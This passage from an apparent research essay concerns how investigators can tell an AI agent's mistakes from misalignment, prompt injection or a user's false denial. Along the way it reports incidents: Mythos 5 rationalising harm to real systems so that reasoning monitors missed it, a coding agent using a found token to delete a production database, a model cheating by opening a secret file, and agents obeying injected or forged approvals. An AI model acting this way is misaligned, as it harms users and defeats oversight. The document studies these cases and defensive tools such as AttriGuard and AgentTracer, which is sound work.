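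A shopping agent could do the same thing by finding a reason to dismiss every sign that its user didn't want the shirt. Calling this a misreading would be too generous, but an investigator might find no point at which the agent represented the order as unwelcome. Reporting both the dismissals and the lack of such a point would be more accurate than forcing the case into either category.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in another incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. This behaviour looks much more like a very careless mistake about scope.

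Anthropic found that automated monitors that check reasoning text for signs of sabotage or recklessness would also have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### Asking the agent to explain itself

An adjudicator could ask the agent why it bought the shirt. Anthropic tried a version of this by pausing the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, or 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted possible harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

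The point of view used in the question also matters. *Why did my model do that?* describes another experiment, in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking for hints, and sometimes cheated by opening the file that contained it. When asked afterwards about its own run, it called this legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same behaviour in the third person. The post cautions that such answers show how the model judges an action on reflection, not what it intended when it acted.

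An agent's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what caused its action, even when they look sincere. When Kimi K2.5 warned the investors about the surveillance company, it cited protecting investors in every run, legal compliance in 97% of runs, and ethical concerns in 84%. But removing the ethically troubling material reduced the warnings far more than removing any other single factor.

Some evidence supports asking the agent. In *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful more generally, and then trained them back towards good behaviour. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the harmfulness of their output. A post about the study, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the measures,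 but leaves open whether the ratings came from introspection or from a self-description learned in training. Either way, a model that can rate its general character may be unable to report accurately why it placed a particular order.

An agent's own denial is weak evidence about how it tends to behave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models don't confess to when asked directly. Developers don't normally train shopping agents to hide their behaviour, but the experiment shows that a model can have a strong tendency and deny it.

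Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations rather than its words. They asked AI investigators to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Investigators with the tools did no better than those who only read the transcript. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on deliberate deception. For now, a claim from such a tool that a model "knew" something is only suggestive evidence about why the model acted.

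Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. This suggests that it would be better to ask the shirt agent "Would you have bought it if the ban had been the last thing you read?" than "Why did you buy it?", which it could answer with a plausible story. The investigator can check the answer to the first question by running the agent with the ban placed last.

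### The PocketOS deletion

The deleted database that Ji and colleagues cite belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

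*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment when it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. Nobody had to confirm the deletion. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, though the company eventually recovered its data.

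Crane's claim that he never wanted this is easy to believe. It is harder to tell whether the agent knew he didn't want it. Crane's headline presents the agent's answer as a confession, but Alvim (2026) replies in *Bad Vibes* that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can.

Alvim is right that the text isn't an admission in the ordinary sense. It shows that the model could connect the deletion to the rules once somebody asked about the disaster, but not that it had made the connection before sending the request. The agent's reasoning text from just before the request would be much better evidence of that.

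An investigator could rebuild the environment with fake data and test the main explanations separately:

| Explanation | Change to the environment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thought the volume held only staging data | Label the volume clearly as live customer data | Deletions stop |
| The agent knew the data was live but thought it could delete it | Add the label and a specific ban on deleting this volume | Deletions stop with the ban but not with the label alone |
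| The agent expected Crane to object and went ahead | Add the label and the ban | Deletions continue |

A commenter in a FreeBSD forum discussion of Crane's post similarly suggested recreating the incident in a sandbox with bait and waiting. That could take a long time if the agent deletes the volume in only one run in a thousand. Starting each run just after the agent found the token would be quicker.

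Without such reruns, a mistake seems the most likely explanation. The agent had little to gain by knowingly deleting live customer data, since that wouldn't have helped with its work in staging. Given how Ji and colleagues' agents behaved, the recklessness of the deletion isn't much evidence of intent. But the agent did have explicit safety rules, and a willingness like Mythos's to explain them away would also fit the known facts.

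Who should pay for the 30 hours may not depend on what the agent knew. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have required a second confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane himself blamed "systemic failures".

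Regulators may be sceptical when a company blames an agent it built. Brinsa reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

### Classifying incidents from outside

Most people who hear about a case like PocketOS have only a social media post to go on. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to shared chats. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts and scored the relevant ones out of nine for how clearly they showed scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, they found 698 incidents that scored five or more. The monthly number of these incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose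 only 1.7-fold.

Growing publicity alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, although people were probably also using agents more. The rise doesn't show how many agents knew their users would object. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count related behaviour that involves no concealment. Their description of misalignment includes any single action that goes against the user's intentions, whether or not the agent realised it, so it could include an agent that misunderstood an instruction.

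The evidence also comes from the principals themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chat links highly reliable because users can't doctor them. Screenshots are easier to fake, and even a real one may leave out the message in which the user told the agent to go ahead. Outsiders usually can't rerun the agent, so they can't do the experiments that would tell a mistake from misalignment.

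### Two agents and one wrong address

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a harder test of the method, using two agents whose records show the same wrong payment. A user asks each agent to pay $500 to a friend whose email address contains the name "thompson". One agent also has a hidden instruction to send the money to an address spelled "thompsom" instead, and does so. The other pays the friend correctly, but researchers then edit its records to change every "thompson" to "thompsom". The investigator has to write a report that incriminates only the agent that knew it was paying the wrong address.

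An investigator with everything the agents read could quickly tell which agent knew the address was wrong. That agent had the friend's correct address in its context and paid a different one. The other agent had only the misspelled address in its context, so it paid the person it appeared to have been asked to pay. In real life, this could happen if the user had mistyped the address in their contacts.

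Attributing intent is harder if the investigator can't see the hidden instruction. An agent with the correct address in its context might also have got one letter wrong by accident. Rerunning the agent would help, because an accidental error should rarely produce the same wrong letter twice, while an agent following a hidden instruction should keep paying the same stranger. If it does, the investigator still has to find out who wrote the instruction.

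## Manipulation: actions caused by someone else's text

An agent that keeps paying the same stranger may be following an instruction it found in an email, a web page or a file. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is the main form of manipulation. An investigator who suspects prompt injection can look for the text that caused the payments.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection resembles a much older security problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let the compiler write files in its own directory to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote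 the billing records.

The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have directed the compiler to it.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy too, since it has its user's authority to spend money and also processes text from people without that authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this is harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software. A database can treat a customer's input strictly as data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between data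 and instructions. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage, such as by giving a model that is processing a stranger's email only the permissions one would give that stranger.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that as long as agents can't verify everything they read, they can't block every prompt injection without also refusing some legitimate requests.

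### Why the payment service sees only a valid credential

In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the inbox agent is allowed to read a stranger's request for payment but not to act on it. The manipulation succeeds when the inbox agent passes the request to the finance agent without that read-only limit. The finance agent then does its normal job of making the payments that the inbox agent requests, using a genuine credential that covers payments. The payment service receives the same request it would have received if the user had asked the agents to pay the invoice.

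Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking both who gave authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. The payment looks fine if one checks only the authority, because the user did give these agents access to the account. It looks suspicious only once someone notices that the reason for paying came from a stranger. The provider's software could label all text in the agent's context with its source, and could also require new authorisation for any payment after the agent has read untrusted text.

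Few organisations seem to have the records needed to detect the problem. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

### AttriGuard: testing a tool call before it runs

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what caused an agent to propose a tool call. Many other defences search for text that looks like an attack, which an attacker can rephrase in endless ways. The paper classes a tool call as "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what the agent has done so far, and as "observation-driven" if the agent would produce it only because untrusted content influenced it more than the task warrants. For example, an invoice can legitimately supply an amount or an account number, but not a new task.

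In principle, one could measure this influence by comparing two probabilities. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the agent makes call *c* after reading the original content, and *p*₀(*c*) the probability if that content could supply evidence but no new instructions. The "control effect" of the content is then:

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Suppose the agent makes the invoice payment in 90% of runs with the original email and in 3% of runs without its influence. The payment is 30 times as likely with the original email, so the control effect, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 3.4. The agent might make a call to open the next invoice in 95% of runs either way, which gives an effect of zero.

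AttriGuard doesn't calculate these probabilities, which would take many runs. It uses a quicker test:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. Another model rewrites the outside content the agent has read. It turns anything formatted like a tool call into ordinary prose, and turns commands into third-person statements about what the text contains. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
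3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same history of actions but the rewritten content.
4. If the agent no longer calls the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it makes an identical call, the original goes ahead. If it calls the same tool with different details, a separate model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

Keeping the history fixed prevents harmless differences between two runs from building up and looking like manipulation. The rewritten text is used only for the test, because rewriting can lose useful details. In an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks under the normal procedure, but 62% when it worked directly from the rewritten text.

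He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models on 882 attacks in simulated workplace, travel and banking tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% against an unprotected Llama 3.3 70B. None succeeded against either model with AttriGuard. AttriGuard made runs about three times as long, and Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 60% to 54%.

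They then simulated attackers who knew how the defence worked and could make up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. These attackers succeeded in four cases (7%) against Gemini and six (10%) against Llama. Against the other defences tested, they succeeded in 25% to 82% of cases. This test is much more informative than the fixed attacks, because several defences that failed it had blocked every fixed attack. Both models are well behind today's best, so the comparison between defences matters more than the exact rates.

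All the successful attacks against AttriGuard were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. The agent could easily see the visit as a sensible way to research its task, so the attacker didn't need to instruct it.

An adjudicator shouldn't treat the label "intent-supported" as proof that the user authorised an action. Suppose the shirt agent ignores the ban on buying for reasons unrelated to the shop's page. It would probably place the same order after AttriGuard rewrote the page, and AttriGuard would let the order through. This result would show that instructions on the page probably didn't cause the order, which points towards misreading or misalignment.

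### AgentTracer: finding the source afterwards

AttriGuard works live, so it can stop a payment. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) works only after someone has noticed a suspicious action in the logs, and traces that action back to the text that caused it.

The system finds the user request that preceded the action and derives a scope from it. Since requests rarely mention every step, it adds supporting steps from a database of common operations. Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether the total in a payroll file exceeds $1 million and, if so, to email only a summary to an external auditor. The agent may find and open the file, even though the user didn't mention either step, but the scope limits the recipient to that auditor and the attachment to the summary. Some of this scope is guesswork, as it is whenever a scope is derived from a vague request.

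AgentTracer then uses the agent's reasoning text to work out what led to each tool call. It marks a call as drifting from the request if the action, its target or one of its conditions falls outside the scope. It follows the drifting calls back from the suspicious action to where they began. If they began with outside content, it classifies the case as prompt injection and reports where that content came in. Otherwise, it does not determine whether the agent misunderstood the request or made some other error.

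Yao and colleagues tested the method on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It detected 97% of the attacks and found the line where the planted text entered for 94%. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it again found the right line 94% of the time, compared with 40% to 76% for other methods.

In logs without any attack, it wrongly marked only 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). The researchers had excluded another 25 steps because the agent had departed from the request, although nobody had planted anything. So such drift alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

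The researchers didn't test how often AgentTracer wrongly attributes an agent's own mistake to an innocent source. This could be a serious problem in the shirt case, where the agent finds a shirt on an ordinary product page and orders it despite the ban. The order is out of scope, and the agent's reasoning links it to the page, which is external content. Under AgentTracer's published rule, this would apparently count as prompt injection, even if the page contained only a photo and a price.

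An investigator could check by rerunning the agent from just before the order with a rewritten page, much as AttriGuard does. If the agent still buys the shirt, the page probably didn't cause the purchase. The two methods work well together here because AgentTracer can find the suspect text in a long log and the rerun can test whether that text affected the purchase.

AgentTracer also relies on the agent's reasoning text. When the researchers ignored the links that text provided and connected tool calls in the order they occurred, the share of attacks traced to the right line fell from 91% to 74%.

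### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Most of the ways shops try to influence buyers aren't manipulation. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a shirt for under $30, and a shop truthfully states on its page that only two are left. The agent buys one immediately when it might otherwise have kept looking. The notice affected the agent's choice, but the purchase was still within the user's instructions.

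Such influence can still cost the user money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two matched products, one with an added selling point such as low stock or high sales. They then raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. Six selling points that had each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. On a $25 shirt, that is between 40 cents and $5.35. Buecheler and colleagues caution that this influence isn't necessarily irrational, since high sales may be useful information.

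The case is harder if the user said not to buy anything and the agent bought the shirt because of an accurate notice that only two were left. The agent wouldn't have bought it without the notice, so a purely causal definition would count this as manipulation. But it seems wrong to call an accurate stock notice manipulation because the agent ignored its instructions. A better explanation is misreading if the agent thought the user would approve, or misalignment if it didn't.

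A dishonest description can make an order outside the user's request look like one within it, as when the user asks for a cotton shirt and the shop describes a polyester one as cotton. I would call this manipulation, even though the page contains no instruction. If the shop lies about something the user never mentioned, such as how many customers bought the shirt, the order is still within the request. The user may well deserve a refund from the shop for being misled, but would be wrong to say they never authorised the order.

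Rewriting the page wouldn't expose the lie about cotton, because AttriGuard tries to preserve factual content. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Paying is appropriate if that's true; otherwise the email is an attack. They also tested two prompt-injection filters on thousands of emails, half of which claimed that someone had authorised the agent to act. The filters did about as well as chance at telling these from neutral emails. An adjudicator has to check such claims at the source, by asking the department head or reading the shirt's label.

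Some merchants will write pages specifically to sway agents. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that researchers distinguish instructions hidden in a page's code from emotional or authoritative wording that skews an agent's reasoning. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) compares similar tactics in a simulated market. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Ordinary marketing tactics led more vulnerable models to pay manipulative sellers more, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to those sellers.

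Hiding text from human visitors is good evidence that a merchant has something to hide, but it doesn't make the text manipulative. Most visitors never see the image descriptions that pages include for blind people, for example. What the text gets the agent to do matters more. Praise for a shirt, visible or hidden, gives the agent something to consider in its comparison, but an instruction to skip the comparison replaces the user's task with the merchant's, even if the merchant prints it in large letters.

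This is manipulation even if the agent then buys a shirt for under $30, because the user asked the agent to choose and the merchant chose instead. But it may be hard to prove, since the agent might have picked that shirt anyway.

Text becomes manipulation when it changes the agent's task or limits, or when it gives false information about whether an action meets those limits. Persuasion affects only the agent's choice among actions the user permitted.

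A forwarded message complicates this because the principal may want the agent to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a user forwards a plumber's email with the note "please deal with this". The email contains a $200 bill and a request for the phone numbers of everyone in the building. The user has probably authorised the payment but not the disclosure. AgentTracer makes a similar distinction: if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks.

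He and colleagues exclude cases where the user hands over the decision completely, such as by asking an agent to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit. This exclusion is reasonable for a security test, but it leaves out some of the hardest disputes. Suppose the plumber's bill is fake. The user saw it and told the agent to deal with it, so the fraudster deceived them both, and the case looks more like an ordinary invoice scam.

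Agents don't always separate the authorised parts of a message from the unauthorised ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 email threads in which a colleague made one request the user had authorised and one the user hadn't. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated the limit explicitly, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

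### False trails

A principal could write the manipulative text themselves and later use it as an excuse. They could publish a purchase request on a web page they control, or email it to themselves from another account, and then ask their agent to read it. Once the goods arrive, they could tell the bank that someone had hijacked their agent. They would have a financial motive, because manipulation is the explanation most likely to get a credit card holder a refund.

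AttriGuard could correctly find that the email caused the order, and AgentTracer could correctly identify the email as the source, but neither method establishes who wrote it. Finding an injection therefore doesn't clear the principal, because if they wrote the email, they authorised the purchase indirectly and their denial is false.

The adjudicator needs evidence of where the text came from:

| Evidence | Points to a stranger | Points to the principal |
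|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the page or email account | Someone with no connection to the principal | The principal or someone they know |
| When the text appeared | Long before the task | Shortly before the task |
| Who else received it | Other people's agents came across it too | Only this agent did |
| How well it fits the task | It would work on many agents | It matches details of a private request |
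| How the agent found it | Through an ordinary search | The principal sent it to an obscure page |
| Who gained | A stranger | The principal or someone they know |

How closely the text fits the user's task may be especially useful evidence. He and colleagues point out that a realistic attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for, so they have to write text that works across many tasks. Text that closely matches a private request suggests that its author knew about the request. But an attacker who has broken into the user's email could know about it too, so a close match is far from conclusive.

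Earlier failed attempts may also help show who was behind an attack. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and recommends logging failed tool calls as well as the model's full input and output. A stranger would presumably practise on their own agent, so if the principal's account contains several failed attempts with slightly different versions of the same text, the principal should have to explain them.

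A cryptographic signature can help show which account or mail server sent a message, but not who was using the account. The adjudicator should also get the provider's copy of the text as the agent received it, because whoever controls a web page can change or delete it after the purchase.

False trails can also incriminate an honest principal. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, attackers wrote emails containing forged approvals from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted one of these and wrote in its reasoning that the user had "explicitly stated" their permission. An adjudicator who read only that reasoning would conclude that the user was lying. To find the forgery, the adjudicator would have to check whether the approval appeared in the messages the user actually sent.

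## Regret, false memory and deliberate denial

Even a genuine approval in the user's own messages doesn't establish what the user knew when they gave it or what they remember now. Suppose the agent in the shirt example had displayed "Buy this shirt for $30?" and the provider's log records a tap on "Approve", but the user still tells the bank, "I never authorised that." The adjudicator then has to treat the user as a witness, who could be lying or honestly mistaken.

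| State of mind | What the user would say in private | Is the denial a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I bought it, and I wish I hadn't." | Only if they mean it literally |
| Sincere false memory | "I never approved a shirt." | No, but it is false |
| Approval without reading | "I tapped something, but I didn't know it was for a shirt." | No |
| Deliberate vagueness | "I didn't tell it to buy one, but I hoped it would." | Not word for word, but it misleads |
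| Lying | "I approved it, and I want my money back." | Yes |

Deliberate vagueness is a slightly different case, in which the user saw no approval screen and told the agent to "sort out something for Saturday" to avoid deciding about the money themselves.

People can also move from one state to another. A user who starts by lying may end up believing the story after telling it to the bank for two months.

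### When regret sounds like denial

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Where a user had handed Claude a personal decision or message, the stronger model also checked for signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said".

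It found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, then made remarks along the lines of "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

These users knew that they had sent the messages. When they said "It wasn't me", they meant that the words didn't sound like them. A bank employee who heard the same remark about a purchase could easily record it as a claim of fraud, especially if the form offered only a few reasons. An adjudicator should therefore let the user describe what happened in their own words before asking whether they authorised it.

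The 0.018% figure is probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so. It is also weak evidence of how often people regret what agents do, since these users pressed "send" themselves.

### How memory changes once the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember one's earlier expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they were. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher estimates than they really had for events they believed had happened. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

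After an ugly shirt arrives, a user who had only vaguely wondered whether the agent might buy something could remember having been firmly against it. The bias also affects adjudicators, who will find it easier to believe that an instruction obviously ruled out an order if they know the order went wrong. This is another reason to hide the outcome from the fresh readers who interpret the instruction.

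People can also come to remember things that never happened. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people descriptions of four childhood events. One, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented, and a quarter of the participants came to remember it at least partly. A replication published in 2023, with 123 people, found a rate of 35%. The false story seemed to come from the participant's family and concerned something decades old, so false memories of last week's shopping are probably much rarer. But an adjudicator who begins by asking "So you told it not to buy anything?" is making the kind of suggestion these experiments relied on.

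People sometimes fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The same group later ran a similar experiment with 180 supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

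*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the method in a setting closer to AI. Its 50 online participants compared pairs of text responses and wrote down reasons for their preferences. On some trials, the researchers presented the response a participant had rejected as the one they had chosen.

Choice blindness experiments are about people who accept a choice they didn't make, while a user who denies a purchase is rejecting one, so the experiments give a bank little support for doubting its customer's memory. If anything, they suggest that some users will look at an order their agent got wrong, assume they asked for it and even find reasons for it. That makes silence about earlier orders weaker evidence that the user authorised them. All of this research also tested choices that people had just made themselves, so how far it applies to a task delegated the day before is a guess.

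### Approving without reading

The evidence is much better on whether people read what they approve, and some of it comes from people supervising AI agents.

Older research on click-through consent suggests that people often agree to terms they haven't read. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to hand over a first-born child as payment. But an approval screen for buying a shirt is one line long, so people probably notice more of what they are approving.

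They do better, but by less than one would hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and each request described the action in plain language, including any amount of money.

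| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Overall, the group approved 40% of these actions. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each. Participants reported feeling highly in control whichever permission system they used.

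Some of them may have read the request and decided they wanted a lounge pass. In that case they authorised it, even though it wasn't part of the original task. The spread from 21% to 88% shows that people weren't pressing "allow" blindly. But the trip wasn't real and nobody was spending their own money, so the study can't show how many would have wanted the pass once they were billed for it.

Another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had banned a type of action were never asked to approve it. Still, a user who truthfully says "I told it to ask me before spending anything" may also have approved the purchase.

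Software developers see far more of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

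Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so an approved plan is better evidence of what a user wanted than an approved command.

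Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% for developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% for those who didn't. The developers reported their own habits and weren't a representative sample, but people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be higher.

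Reading a permission prompt doesn't always tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file, and the user can't tell from the prompt what that code does.

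People who do check are often wrong about how well they checked. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A principal who insists "I checked everything it did" may therefore be sincere and still have approved the disputed action.

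The user who tapped "Approve" without reading authorised the shirt purchase without meaning to buy the shirt, like the coffee buyer who approves a price by reflex. An adjudicator can record both facts in one finding, which would be more accurate than calling the user a liar. Making the user pay might still be fair, since nobody else could have read the screen for them, but that argument is weaker if it was the fiftieth approval screen they had seen that day.

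### Giving a goal and avoiding the means

Some principals don't want to know what their agent will do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to request it explicitly.

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a 6 every time earned the most. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to do it, using one of three interfaces. In the first study, with 597 people, delegation was compulsory. In the second, with 801, it was optional and about half chose it. The rates of honesty were almost the same in both:

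| How the participant gave instructions | What cheating required | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | Telling the program which false number to report | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | Picking examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Moving the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

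The scoring accounts for some of the drop to 15%. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%. Köbis and colleagues also compared the sizes of the reported rolls, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. The general pattern is therefore convincing, but the dial's 15% shouldn't be read as the share of people who are honest when they delegate.

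The result fits earlier research on "moral wiggle room", the excuses people find for acting selfishly without feeling selfish. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave $5, and 74% chose the even split. In another version, participants could see the stranger's payments only by clicking a button, which was free, but 44% never clicked. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues similarly found that about 40% of people avoid such information when they can.

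Delegation to other people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a study by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which principals in a sharing game tended to pick the agents who would give away the least. But the paper's own experiment found that people acted more generously when they delegated to artificial agents, so delegation doesn't always make people more selfish.

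Most people instruct agents in ordinary language rather than by setting a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die task, the writers classed about 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while independent readers classed 40% that way. Either some writers described their instructions too kindly or the readers were too suspicious, and an adjudicator with a vague instruction has the same difficulty telling which.

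The agents' behaviour differed more than their instructions did. When clearly asked to cheat fully in the die task and a similar one about taxes, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests, while the AI models complied with about 60% to 95%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But a compliant agent also spares the boss from having to state what they want, which a human assistant's refusal would force them to do.

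Suppose a user tells an agent, "Get me a refund for these shoes," and the agent falsely tells the shop that the sole fell off. The user says they never told it to lie. Whether they authorised the lie seems to depend mostly on whether the agent could have reached the goal honestly. In the die task it couldn't, because the only way to raise profit was to misreport, so anyone who set the dial to "maximize profit" had authorised misreporting. A shop may well refund unworn shoes, so the request alone doesn't authorise a lie.

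Whether the user turned down a chance to find out what the agent was doing also matters. If the shop had already refused a refund and the user added "whatever it takes, and don't tell me how", the denial is very hard to accept. US law calls a similar idea wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

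Not knowing how the agent carried out a task shouldn't alone count against a principal. People delegate so that they don't have to follow every step, and a user who leaves the agent to handle a refund overnight is using it as intended. Ignorance is suspicious when the user expects the agent to do something bad and arranges not to see it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun denied ordering its attack on a software maintainer. This is the best-documented real case of such a denial, and much about it remains uncertain even though the operator published a long statement.

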